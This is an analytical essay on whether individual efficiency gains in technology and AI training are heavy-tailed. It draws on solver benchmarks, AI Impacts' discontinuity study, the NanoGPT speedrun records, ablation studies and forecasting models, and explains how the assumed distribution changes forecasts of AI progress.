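Optimisation solvers are programs that find the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to route deliveries. In linear programming the quantities can take any value, while in mixed-integer programming some must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send, which makes the problems much harder. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) ran solvers from both ends of that period and separated the contributions of software and hardware.

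| Problem type | Speed-up from algorithms | Speed-up from hardware | Algorithms' share of the total log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | about 9x | about 20x | 42% |
| Mixed-integer | about 50x | about 20x | 57% |

The algorithmic gains averaged about 12 per cent a year over 19 years for linear problems and 23 per cent for mixed-integer ones. If no release made the solvers slower, no single release can have contributed an average speedup of more than about 50x (a log gain of 3.9) on mixed-integer problems. But 19 equal gains of 23 per cent would give the same total as one 50x gain. Comparisons of successive releases can show which pattern is closer to what happened, and *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists several studies that follow one solver, CPLEX, through the 1990s and 2000s.

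Koch and colleagues also report very high variance between problems, which the averages hide. A technique that speeds up one kind of problem a thousandfold and leaves the rest unchanged will look modest on average. They add that the figures considerably understate algorithmic progress, because today's solvers can solve in seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve. Such problems have no finite speed-up, and leaving them out of the average removes the cases that would show the heaviest tail.

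### Jumps in historical trends

Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts searched history for the largest jumps in technological progress they could find. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on 37 technological trends. AI Impacts measures each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. Ten events clearly contributed more than a century of progress at once, and Grace lists five more that contributed between ten and a hundred years.

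If a trend grows by a fixed percentage each year, the size of a jump in years of progress equals the jump's log gain divided by the trend's yearly log gain. The same multiplier therefore equals more years on a slower trend.

| Trend before the jump | Years of progress in a 10x jump | Multiplier needed for a century's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 231 | 2.7x |
| 40% a year | 7 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
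| 3x a year | 2 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

If AI training methods become three times as efficient each year, a new 10x method is worth about two years of progress. A method worth a century of progress would have to improve efficiency by a factor far larger than the number of operations in any training run. The ten large jumps are therefore not directly comparable with AI efficiency gains, because when gains are measured in years of progress, a heavy tail can come entirely from a few very slow trends, much as a heavy tail in dollars can come from a few very large markets.

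The jumps are still hard to reconcile with thin tails on the trends where they occurred. If improvements on a trend averaged a year of progress and their sizes followed an exponential distribution, about one in 22,000 would exceed ten years and practically none would exceed a century. Searching for extreme cases makes them seem more common than they are, but it can't produce cases that would almost never happen. An exponential distribution doesn't fit those trends unless the average improvement was worth decades.

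How often such jumps happen is much less certain. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* proposes using their prevalence as a starting point for expectations about AI. But the project collected around ninety suggestions of possibly discontinuous change, many of them from questions posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019), and people who answer such questions will think of dramatic cases first. The project did not try to estimate the frequency of jumps rigorously, because it did not choose trends arbitrarily (AI Impacts, 2015).

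The counts are weak evidence of this bias. In a Pareto distribution with an index of 1, there are nine jumps of 10 to 100 years for every jump of more than 100 years. AI Impacts found only one jump of 10 to 100 years for every two larger ones. Medium-sized jumps may really be rare, but it is more likely that fewer people remembered them or that fewer of them passed the project's test for a clear break in the trend.

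The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* estimates a lower rate of large jumps. It compares AI Impacts' finding that 32 per cent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump with a separate count in which 12 of 50 technologies had a "big" jump. The post assumes that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 8 per cent. The one-third is a guess, but the fourfold difference between the two rates shows how much the estimate depends on which technologies someone examines.

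### Yearly changes in cost

In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) took a more systematic approach, using the historical costs of 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. The shocks are normally distributed, and part of each one carries over into the following year. To test the model, they forecast costs from many past dates, using only the years just before each date to estimate the trend and volatility, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. After rescaling, the errors for different technologies and forecast lengths fell close to the single curve the model predicts.

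Near-normal yearly changes are evidence against very heavy-tailed improvements. Suppose a technology receives 300 improvements a year whose log gains follow a Pareto curve with Bing's index of 1.15 and a minimum of 0.0001. In about one year in 87, a single improvement will double the technology's performance. A set of 1,000 yearly changes, pooled from many technologies, should contain 11 or 12 such years. If the yearly log gain were instead normal with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a doubling would occur about once in 2.4 million years. Having more improvements per year would not make the yearly total approach a normal curve, because the variance is infinite when the index is below 2.

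When the tail index is above 2, yearly data are far less informative about the distribution of single improvements. The variance is then finite, so the sum of enough independent improvements looks normal except in its far tail. Sums of exponential or equal log gains are also close to normal. Near-normal yearly totals are therefore compatible with many distributions of single improvements, including some that are moderately heavy-tailed.

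Even the evidence against a low index has gaps. Farmer and Lafond estimated each technology's volatility from only a few years of data, so the error curve they predict is a Student t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, and an occasional large shock would not stand out much against it. Costs also respond slowly to inventions. A factory may use its old equipment for years after something better appears, which spreads one large gain over several yearly changes. And a cost series usually follows a single technology, so the switch from horses to cars would appear as the end of one series and the start of another, with no jump in either.

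The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they count different things.

| Study | One observation | Sample | Result | Implication for log gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azevedo and colleagues | One change to Bing | 1,466 experiments | Tail index of about 1.15 | Heavy tail, observed only up to 0.015 |
| Sherry and Thompson | One algorithm family | 113 families | Nearly half barely improved; 14% gained over 1,000% a year | Very unequal between fields |
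| Koch and colleagues | Average speed-up over two decades | Two types of problem | 9x and 50x | Totals of 2.2 and 3.9, with unknown steps |
| Grace | One historical jump | 37 trends | Ten jumps of over a century | Large jumps occur, but their log gains depend on the trend |
| Farmer and Lafond | One year of one technology | 53 technologies | Near-normal changes | Evidence against an index below 2 without an upper limit |

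An upper limit on the size of an improvement resolves the sharpest apparent conflict, which is between Bing's index of 1.15 and the near-normal yearly costs. If there are still 300 improvements a year with an index of 1.15, but none exceeds 1.5 per cent, about the largest gain seen at Bing, the technology improves by about 13 per cent a year, give or take 1.5 percentage points, and the yearly changes are close to normal. The top 2 per cent of improvements still supply 27 per cent of the log gain, nearly three times their share under an exponential distribution, so engineers who test each idea would see uneven progress even though the yearly totals look smooth.

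One technology's history gives little evidence of where the limit lies. Even without a limit, a single improvement would double performance only once in 87 years on average, so a fifty-year record would more likely than not contain no such improvement.

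## How large are the individual efficiency gains measured in AI?

No AI laboratory has published anything like Bing's archive of 1,466 experiments. Companies keep most of their test results private, and research papers mainly report methods that worked, each compared with a baseline the researchers chose. Three sources come closest to a direct sample of individual gains: record times from a public contest, a set of experiments that each changed one component of a small model, and one executive's description of what AI companies find.

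### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and it must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. Entrants may change almost anything except the text. Each record-holder publishes their code, and the next entrant starts from it.

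METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speed-up of 31x and a log gain of 3.45. *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's record page, lists the times of the first 41 records, from which we can calculate the log gain of each step. (The organisers re-timed record 21 twice, after changing the rules and then the software. The calculations here leave out both re-timings.) These are the five largest steps:

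| Record | Main changes | Minutes before and after | Multiplier | Log gain | Share of 3.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Four changes to the network and its starting weights | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding of word order | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a faster way to compute attention over long texts | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 | 0.36 | 10% |
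| 9 | Extra connections between layers, two training adjustments | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 | 0.28 | 8% |
| 3 | The Muon optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 | 0.23 | 7% |

All five came in the first six months. METR reported in July 2026 that no record after the nineteenth had contributed more than 8 per cent, so no later step displaces them.

The median log gain of the first 40 steps is 0.033, a speed-up of about 3 per cent. The next 36 steps average only 0.014, so the median for all 76 is lower, probably about 0.015. If so, the largest step is about 25 times the median. The top five steps account for 47 per cent of the total, compared with an average of about 24 per cent for samples of 76 from an exponential distribution.

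That looks like a heavy tail in log gains, but most of the effect comes from pooling two very different periods:

| Steps | Total log gain | Median | Share of the top five | Average share under an exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 (to January 2025) | 2.73 | 0.084 | 59% | 58% |
| Next 20 (to October 2025) | 0.25 | 0.010 | 54% | 58% |
| All 40 | 2.98 | 0.033 | 54% | 37% |

Within each period, the steps are about as unequal as an exponential distribution would make them, though twenty steps are too few to rule out a heavier tail in either period. The combined data are more unequal than that because the average step was eleven times as large in the first period as in the second.

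The early steps were probably larger because the baseline was outdated. It was a clean copy of GPT-2, a design from 2019, so entrants could speed it up with methods that other researchers had already published. METR used an AI model to help classify the records by where their ideas came from. Imported ideas contributed 6.7x (55 per cent of the log gain), adapted ideas 3.0x (32 per cent) and ideas invented in the contest 1.6x (14 per cent). Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The largest steps therefore mostly reflect how far the starting code lagged behind the literature, and are weak evidence about the size of new discoveries.

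METR also graded the ideas by depth. Shallow and moderate ones, such as adopting a new software library, contributed about 21x. The deep ideas and the one METR classed as a breakthrough, Muon, contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5x. Muon is only fifth in the table, but it spread further than any other idea from the contest, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 have used it. So a step's log gain in the contest is a poor guide to how much the idea mattered elsewhere.

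By April 2026 the contest had reached 82 records and a total speed-up of 33x, according to METR. On a log scale, the 18 steps up to record 19 account for 76 per cent of that speed-up and the 63 steps since for 24 per cent. In May, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), by three Yale students, described a submission that cut the time from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. AI agents have helped set a few of the later records, with gains of ordinary size. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) lists three such gains, of 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 per cent.

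### What a record time leaves out

*Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), which describes a contest similar to the NanoGPT speedrun but for models of database tables, warns that its entries are "chronological records, not controlled comparisons". The same caution applies to the NanoGPT speedrun, where the main difficulty is that records don't correspond one-to-one to ideas.

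Record 5, the largest step, combined four changes. If they contributed equally, each had a log gain of about 0.10. Other ideas were spread over several records. Muon first appeared in record 3, its inventors improved it in record 4, and record 6 divided Muon's extra work among the chips. Together these three steps have a log gain of 0.49, or 1.63x, more than any single record.

The contest's second track, for a model of 350 million parameters, shows how much the measured gains depend on how improvements are grouped into records. Its baseline took 5.8 hours. The organiser, Keller Jordan, then scaled up the code from the small track and cut the time to 29.3 minutes, a gain of 12x in a single step. The next six records together gained another 1.2x. That single step accounts for 93 per cent of the track's log gain, but it consists mainly of improvements that had arrived in 19 separate steps on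 the small track, none larger than 1.47x.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* comes closer to counting ideas. It divides the progress of mid-2025 into 16 changes and roughly estimates how many seconds each one saved. One change, an attention window that varies during training, took four code submissions, one of which also contributed to two other changes. The savings range from 0.5 to 4 seconds in a run of nearly three minutes, with a median of 1.5. The four largest make up half of the total, compared with an average of 57 per cent for 16 draws from an exponential distribution. Separating the ideas therefore makes the gains look slightly more even, but the estimates are rounded to the half-second, so the comparison is not very precise.

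The record also omits failures. The Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made training slower or worse. About a third failed in the first run. Several new optimizers needed more steps to warm up than the whole run contains, and other changes saved time in each step but lost it when the software recompiled the program. The idea that worked lets each attention head subtract information that the network already carries elsewhere. It lowered the loss enough for training to stop 30 steps earlier, out of about 1,440, for a net saving of 0.7 per cent.

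Other contributors had similar experiences. One told METR that he spent three days over Christmas testing about 30 ideas, and that one worked, for a gain of 3.1 per cent. When METR gave the code for record 78 to an AI agent based on GPT-5.5, the agent produced about 650 variants and made it about 1 per cent faster. The company Prime Intellect ran agents on a related contest for optimizers and released the logs of roughly 10,000 runs.

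If 29 ideas in 30 gain nothing, gains are far more unequal across ideas than across records. But the tail index stays the same, because adding failures reduces the chance of exceeding any given gain by the same factor. The failures matter more for comparisons with Bing, whose sample includes every experiment that passed the quality checks, good or bad. They also matter for predicting how much progress a given number of attempts will bring.

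Noise makes the smallest gains hard to detect. The loss varies from run to run, so contestants have to repeat a run many times to show that a change meets the target. The students could not detect an effect on the loss smaller than about 0.0014, which near the target corresponds, by their figures, to about 0.8 per cent of the training time. Many real improvements may fall below this limit. Counting them would lower the median gain and raise the ratio of the largest gain to the median.

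The contest measures time, while forecasters usually count operations, but the total gains are similar by either measure. The organisers' baseline trained on 10 billion tokens, and by early 2025 the record needed only 0.73 billion, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, an archived copy of the contest's page. That is nearly a 14x reduction, close to the 15x reduction in time. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a post by a member of Gundlach's team, attributes only about 1.1x of the speed-up over the whole contest to factors other than fewer operations. This figure is rough because it relies on AI models' estimates of the operations in each record.

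For a single step, the difference can account for the whole gain. Records 22 to 25 changed only how the chips carried out the calculations, so their multiplier in the forecaster's units should be almost exactly 1. Re-timing can also have a larger effect than a small step. The new timing rules added 2.2 per cent to record 21, which is more than the individual gains of 15 of the next 20 records.

Fixed overheads will matter more as runs get shorter. In the contest for database models, checking the result takes 60 per cent of the record time of 306 seconds. By Amdahl's law, even instantaneous training would speed up the whole run by only 1.67x, a limit set by the timing rules rather than by the state of the art.

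The most serious limitation for a forecaster is the model's small size. A contest run on a model with 124 million parameters can't reveal benefits that appear only at large scale, as most of the transformer's did. It can also reward tricks that work only on small models. Jordan concedes that some of the methods are unlikely to scale, such as logit softcapping, which limits how extreme a model's predictions can be.

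Jordan tested one version, the code from October 2024, on a larger model. That version trained the small model 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the baseline. It trained a model twelve times as large, with 1.5 billion parameters, for $233 instead of $576. This is a gain of 2.5x, or about 70 per cent of the small model's gain in log terms. The comparison isn't exact, because Jordan matched the larger models on a test of common-sense text completion rather than on loss. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is also small by current standards.

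### What a gain of 1 per cent costs

METR wanted to compare AI agents with human researchers on equal budgets, so it needed to estimate the cost of human progress. In July 2026 it estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement in the speedrun takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

For its estimate, METR asked two prolific contributors how long they had spent on six of their records, which brought improvements totalling 9.8 per cent. They reported 142 hours in total. METR also had an AI model read the code for every record and guess the hours. The model's guesses for those six records added up to less than the contributors' figure, so METR multiplied all the model's guesses by 1.58. This gave about 1,650 hours, or $250,000, for the entire contest. Records up to the nineteenth cost only about $200 per 1 per cent improvement, because most of the research behind them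 had been done and paid for elsewhere.

These figures could easily be too low. METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor said he had spent in a year thinking and talking about ideas. Divided among his 18 records, that adds 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported. The correction factor of 1.58 is also uncertain, ranging from 1.07 to 2.62.

The cost of a 1 per cent gain varied widely between records. One contributor spent 5 hours on a one-line change that gained 1.3 per cent, and 16 hours adapting a published method that gained 0.3 per cent. METR found no correlation between the AI model's estimates of effort and the size of the gain. If that is right, greater effort does not explain the larger gains, and we can infer little from a steady average cost about how unequal the gains are.

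METR found that the average cost of a 1 per cent improvement stayed about the same while the training time halved from three minutes to a minute and a half. But it chose this contest partly because progress there had been regular, since its method works badly on problems where breakthroughs come after months without progress. The steady cost is therefore not evidence that AI research in general advances steadily.

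At $2,500 per 1 per cent, a doubling of speed costs about $170,000. These figures measure the cost of a log gain, not its value, which depends on how much is spent on the training it is applied to. At the H100 rental price quoted in *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, $3.44 an hour, one record run in the speedrun costs about 62 cents. A 1 per cent improvement saves about 0.6 cents per run, so it would take some 400,000 runs to recover its cost. A company that applied the same improvement to a $100 million training bill would save $1 million, 400 times the $2,500 it cost to find.

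The cost of finding an improvement can indicate something about its value when a company keeps paying for research until the next improvement is no longer worth its price. A company with a $100 million bill would stop when another 1 per cent improvement cost about $1 million to find, and a company with a $1 billion bill would stop at about $10 million. This limit depends on the company's market size. The speedrun's contributors were mostly competing for credit, so even this link between cost and value is missing there.

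### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the problem of bundled records by undoing one change at a time in their small transformer. They measured these gains:

| Component | Multiplier | Log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalisation (rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it) | 1.87 | 0.63 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.44 | 0.36 |
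| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17 | 0.16 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 | under 0.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues call the distribution skewed, because a handful of changes account for most of the gain. By the standard of an exponential distribution, it is not unusually so. The largest of the five supplies 37 per cent of the summed log gains, while the largest of five exponential draws would supply 46 per cent on average. If we add the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, worth about 6x in small models, it supplies half the total for six changes, against an expected 41 per cent. (These are separate gains, and the components achieve less when combined.)

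All five components are changes that the field considered, and most became standard. The sample excludes the thousands of proposals that nobody adopted and the small adjustments that no one thought worth a paper. This may explain why its median is 1.44x, while the typical speedrun record gained 1 or 2 per cent. The choice of components also affects the upper end, because Gundlach and colleagues did not test better tokenizers, which divide text into tokens, or better training data. They cite estimates of 1.68x for tokenizers and up to 3x for data, both of which they consider highly uncertain. A 3x gain would put data at the top of the table.

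Rotary encoding appears in both samples. Removing it from a modern transformer raised the compute requirement by a factor of 1.44, and adding it to the speedrun's baseline, together with a better learning rate, gave a 1.43x gain. The figures are this close partly by luck, because the learning rate must have contributed something to the second. Still, they suggest that a record time and a controlled comparison can give similar sizes for the same change.

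### An insider's three sizes

Amodei gave a much wider range in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek. He wrote that AI companies frequently find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and every once in a while about 10x. As the head of Anthropic, he has seen far more unpublished results than any outside researcher. But he gave no counts, and nobody outside the companies can check the claim.

The three sizes have log gains of 0.18, 0.69 and 2.30. How much the large ones contribute depends on how often they occur. Amodei's guess at the overall trend, fourfold a year or a log gain of 1.39, puts some limits on that frequency. One 10x gain would equal 20 months of the entire trend. Such gains would supply a third of the trend if they came every five years, and a sixth if they came every ten.

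The small gains can't all be additional either. If a company found one 1.2x gain every month and each kept its full effect, those alone would improve efficiency 8.9x a year, more than twice the trend. So either the small gains come less than once a month, or many of them overlap or apply to only part of the training. The same may be true of the larger gains. A "10x gain" might reduce compute tenfold on one kind of task, such as mathematics, but by much less on average across many tasks. Amodei's figures describe his impression of separate discoveries, and a forecaster can't combine them without knowing what each was measured on.

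### Can these samples fix the tail?

All three samples are skewed, with many small gains and a few much larger ones. None of them is large enough, or chosen neutrally enough, to give a tail index for log gains. The Hill estimator, which Silverberg and Verspagen used on patents, shows the difficulty when we apply it to the first 40 steps of the speedrun:

| Largest steps used | Estimated tail index of the log gain |
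|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.8 |

An index of 3.5 would mean a fairly tame distribution, while one of 0.8 would mean that the average log gain is infinite. With five steps, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.6. The estimator also returns an index even when the data have no Pareto tail. For example, it would typically give about 2 for the top ten of 40 exponential draws. The lower figures in the table reflect the mixture of early and late records as much as the tail of either group.

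The absence of very large steps is also weak evidence that such steps are rare. None of the speedrun's 76 steps up to March 2026 reached 2x. Even if each step were an independent draw from the same distribution, the true rate of steps of 2x or more could still be as high as one in 26, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The steps also don't represent the distribution a forecaster cares about, because nobody could enter a method that needs a large model.

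Amodei's description can't settle the question because very different distributions fit it. In the two examples below, log gains follow either an exponential distribution with an average of 0.5 or a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5 and a minimum of 0.1.

| Gain | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2x | 1 in 4 | 1 in 18 |
| Over 10x | 1 in 100 | 1 in 110 |
| Over 100x | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 310 |
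| Over 1,000x | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 570 |

Under either curve, an executive could fairly say that small gains are frequent, 2x gains occasional and 10x gains rare. The curves give nearly the same chance of a 10x gain, but the chance of a 100x gain is about 30 times as high under the Pareto curve. A company that tested 100 ideas a year would expect a 100x gain once a century under the exponential curve and about once every three years under the Pareto curve.

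## What does the choice of distribution change in a forecast?

A forecast of AI efficiency needs an average rate of progress and an estimate of how unevenly that progress occurs. Published estimates of the average differ from each other far more than one year's progress would differ from the next if step sizes followed an ordinary distribution. The shape of the distribution matters most for estimating the chance of a very large step.

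### The yearly rates that forecasts start from

Ho and colleagues (2024), the source of the 22,000x estimate, found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of nearly three each year between 2012 and 2023. Their paper covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls it the canonical paper on the subject but estimates a much faster rate for recent years.

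Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which lets them compare models never tested on the same benchmark. Their estimate of efficiency progress is higher than earlier ones. Chan and colleagues, who rely on this estimate, give a doubling time of about 4.5 months, or roughly 6x a year.

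MIRI, an institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels of capability, it picked out the models that reached the level with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines, with weights chosen by judgement.

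| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly multiplier | Yearly log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Changes they could account for, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | 0.74 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.04 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models on the common scale | about 6x | 1.85 |
| MIRI | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025, including post-training | 16x to 60x | 2.8 to 4.1 |

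These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow requests and reason, has improved quickly, and the 2024 paper leaves it out. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an earlier model falls, and a latecomer can learn from that model's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it learned from, with about 3 per cent of the training compute. A company at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so a catch-up rate is probably too fast for predicting when new capabilities will appear. It is more useful for predicting how soon other companies will have them. Learning from earlier models can't be the whole explanation, though, because some studies that try to exclude models trained this way also find very fast progress.

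Small samples add a lot of noise. Each line in an analysis like MIRI's is based on a handful of models, and Epoch AI reports that such lines occasionally imply gains of 30,000x a year. Published estimates for pre-training range from about 1.1x to 300x. The essay's author guesses 10x a year for all training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x. But the author finds even 10x hard to reconcile with the models, because it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and doesn't look very different as an algorithm. MIRI expects 20x over the following year, with an interval from 2x to 200x.

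Suppose a forecaster wants to know when training methods will be 1,000 times as efficient as they are now. If efficiency triples every year, it will take 6.3 years. If it doubles every year, it will take ten years, and if it grows 50-fold every year, it will take less than two.

### How forecasting models represent efficiency

Gundlach and colleagues say that many forecasts assume smooth exponential gains in training efficiency, regardless of the amount of compute. Their examples are AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, and GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues makes exactly this assumption. A co-author writes in the Epoch AI essay that the paper treated software progress as exponential and dependent only on time, as if every laboratory had equally good methods on a given date.

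Two papers from 2026 fit the description only in part. Their equations are smooth, but progress depends on research effort and can speed up or slow down. Chan and colleagues study a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. They write A for the quality of the software and E for the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). With the averages they use, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

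The equation contains no individual innovations, because A rises continuously. The time saved by a large step would depend on when it came. A 10x step equals 3.3 doublings. By the same formula, it would save about 11 of the 17 months if it came at the start, when doublings are slow, but only a little over two months if it came at the end.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a similar equation but separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Efficiency here mainly means the efficiency of running models, although the estimate also draws on training data. Progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough. For efficiency, the threshold is the growth rate of research labour, which Tadepalli puts at 0.86 in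 log terms.

The yearly log gain in efficiency has a median of 0.92, or 2.5x a year, and a 95 per cent range from 0.42 to 2.02, or 1.5x to 7.5x. Progress accelerates by itself in 49 per cent of the simulations. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent.

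Tadepalli draws the efficiency rate from a lognormal distribution, which represents uncertainty about the average rate rather than the sizes of individual innovations. Each simulation draws one rate and uses it for every year. If that rate is wrong by 0.5 a year, the total log gain is wrong by 5 after ten years. If the rate instead varied independently each year with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variations would partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the ten-year total would be only about 1.6.

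*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Model, from the group behind AI 2027, is also sensitive to a smooth rate, in this case how fast research taste improves as effective compute grows. The speed of progress in the model after AI takes over coding depends heavily on that rate. Jaffe and Sherburn tested AI systems' experimental taste, meaning how well they design and interpret experiments. They measured how much less experimental compute a system needs than a human expert to get the same result, which is different from the efficiency multiplier of a training method. They then replaced one set of assumptions about the rate, a doubling of taste for every 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, with their own estimate of a doubling for every 4.6 points. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

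They rightly call this a naive extrapolation, because their tasks run on a single chip with quick, clear scoring, and the faster rate dates only from December 2025. The measured skill had doubled every 14 months before then and has doubled every three months since. A smooth model can therefore fail because its rate changes, even without a single large innovation.

### Twenty innovations a year

Suppose 20 innovations a year have an average log gain of 0.055 each. The yearly total then averages 1.10, or about 3x. These inputs are invented, and the results below are calculated from them.

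If the log gains are exponential and independent, the standard deviation of their yearly total is 0.055 × √20, or 0.25. The range within one standard deviation of the average total is 2.3x to 3.8x a year. A single 10x step needs a log gain of 2.30, which is 42 times the average log gain, so the chance of one in a given year is about 1 in 8 × 10¹⁶.

Now suppose the log gains have a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5 and the same average. The minimum is then a third of the average, or 0.0183, and the chance that a single innovation exceeds 10x is

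(0.0183 / 2.30)^1.5 = 0.00071.

With 20 innovations, that gives a chance of 1.4 per cent a year, or 13 per cent over a decade. A 100x step has a chance of 0.5 per cent a year. The yearly total no longer has a finite variance, so we can't give a standard deviation. The median year brings about 2.4x, and roughly seven years in ten fall below the average because rare large steps raise it. A forecaster who measured progress over a few years without a large step would probably underestimate the long-run rate.

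The number of innovations matters as much as the choice of distribution. The next table keeps the yearly average at 3x but divides it among fewer or more innovations.

| Innovations a year | Average log gain | Yearly chance of a 10x step, exponential | Yearly chance, Pareto with index 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 0.055 | practically none | 1.4% |
| 200 | 0.0055 | practically none | 0.4% |

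With two innovations a year, the light-tailed and heavy-tailed curves are nearly the same, and both allow the occasional 10x gain that Amodei describes. An exponential distribution rules out such gains only if its steps are small. A forecaster has to decide what counts as one innovation before arguing about the tail. It could be a speedrun record, a published method, or a change of architecture.

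Exponentially distributed step sizes make little difference to forecast dates. With 20 steps a year, methods become 1,000 times as efficient after 6.3 years, give or take about seven months. By comparison, the same gain would take ten years at a yearly rate of 2x and less than two years at 50x, and both rates are in Epoch AI's interval.

The Pareto distribution also makes it unreliable to average effective compute over many simulated futures. With exponential log gains, the average yearly multiplier is 3.1x, close to the typical one. With Pareto log gains, the average is infinite, so a simulated average depends mostly on the largest draw and tends to keep rising with more runs. Medians and other percentiles don't have this problem.

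### How large is the largest step?

The example has 100 innovations in five years. If their log gains are exponentially distributed, the largest accounts for an average of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) / 100, or 5.2 per cent, of the total log gain. If they follow the Pareto curve with an index of 1.5, the largest accounts for an average of about 14 per cent. In both cases the share shrinks towards zero as the number of innovations grows.

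With an index below 1, it does not shrink to zero. Suppose M is the largest of n gains from a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an index α below 1. All the others are below M, and for large n their sum averages about

n × M^(−α) × M × α / (1 − α).

The factor n × M^(−α) is the expected number of gains above M, and in large samples it averages 1. The total divided by the largest gain therefore averages 1 + α/(1 − α) = 1/(1 − α), which is 3 when the index α is 2/3. The largest innovation would then supply, on average, at least a third of the total log gain, whether the field had produced a hundred innovations or a million.

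### Putting the drug index into the forecast

Sornette inferred an index of 2/3 for the dollar values of new drugs. If a forecaster uses that index for the log gains of AI methods, the average log gain is infinite, so the curve can't be matched to 3x a year. The forecaster might instead match the median innovation, which has a log gain of 0.038 in the exponential example.

| Size of step | Yearly chance with exponential log gains | Yearly chance with a Pareto index of 2/3 |
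|---|---|---|
| Over 10x | practically none | 48% |
| Over 1,000,000x | practically none | 18% |
| Over 6 × 10²³ | none | 8% |

The last row exceeds any possible gain on a training run of 6 × 10²³ operations. A cap at 100x removes the absurd cases, but the average yearly gain is still about 27x, which is three times the intended 3x in log terms. That average also depends heavily on where the forecaster puts the cap. The 27x figure falls within MIRI's range for catch-up progress by coincidence, so the data could appear to support it.

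The forecast is still wrong even if the dollar index is converted properly. If all markets were the same size and value were proportional to the multiplier, an index of 2/3 in dollars would mean that log gains are exponentially distributed with an average of 1.5. Twenty such innovations a year would improve efficiency by a factor of about 10¹³. The log gains now have a light tail, but their average is far too large because the conversion treats differences between markets as differences between methods. The average log gain has to come from measurements of efficiency.

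### Small gains, rare transitions and growing compute

Even without a Pareto tail, a forecaster can mix small gains with rare transitions instead of assuming only many small exponential steps. Suppose 10x transitions arrive at random, about once every ten years. They contribute 0.23 to the average yearly log gain, and the 20 small innovations supply the remaining 0.87. A year without a transition then brings a 2.4x gain, and a year with one transition brings a 24x gain.

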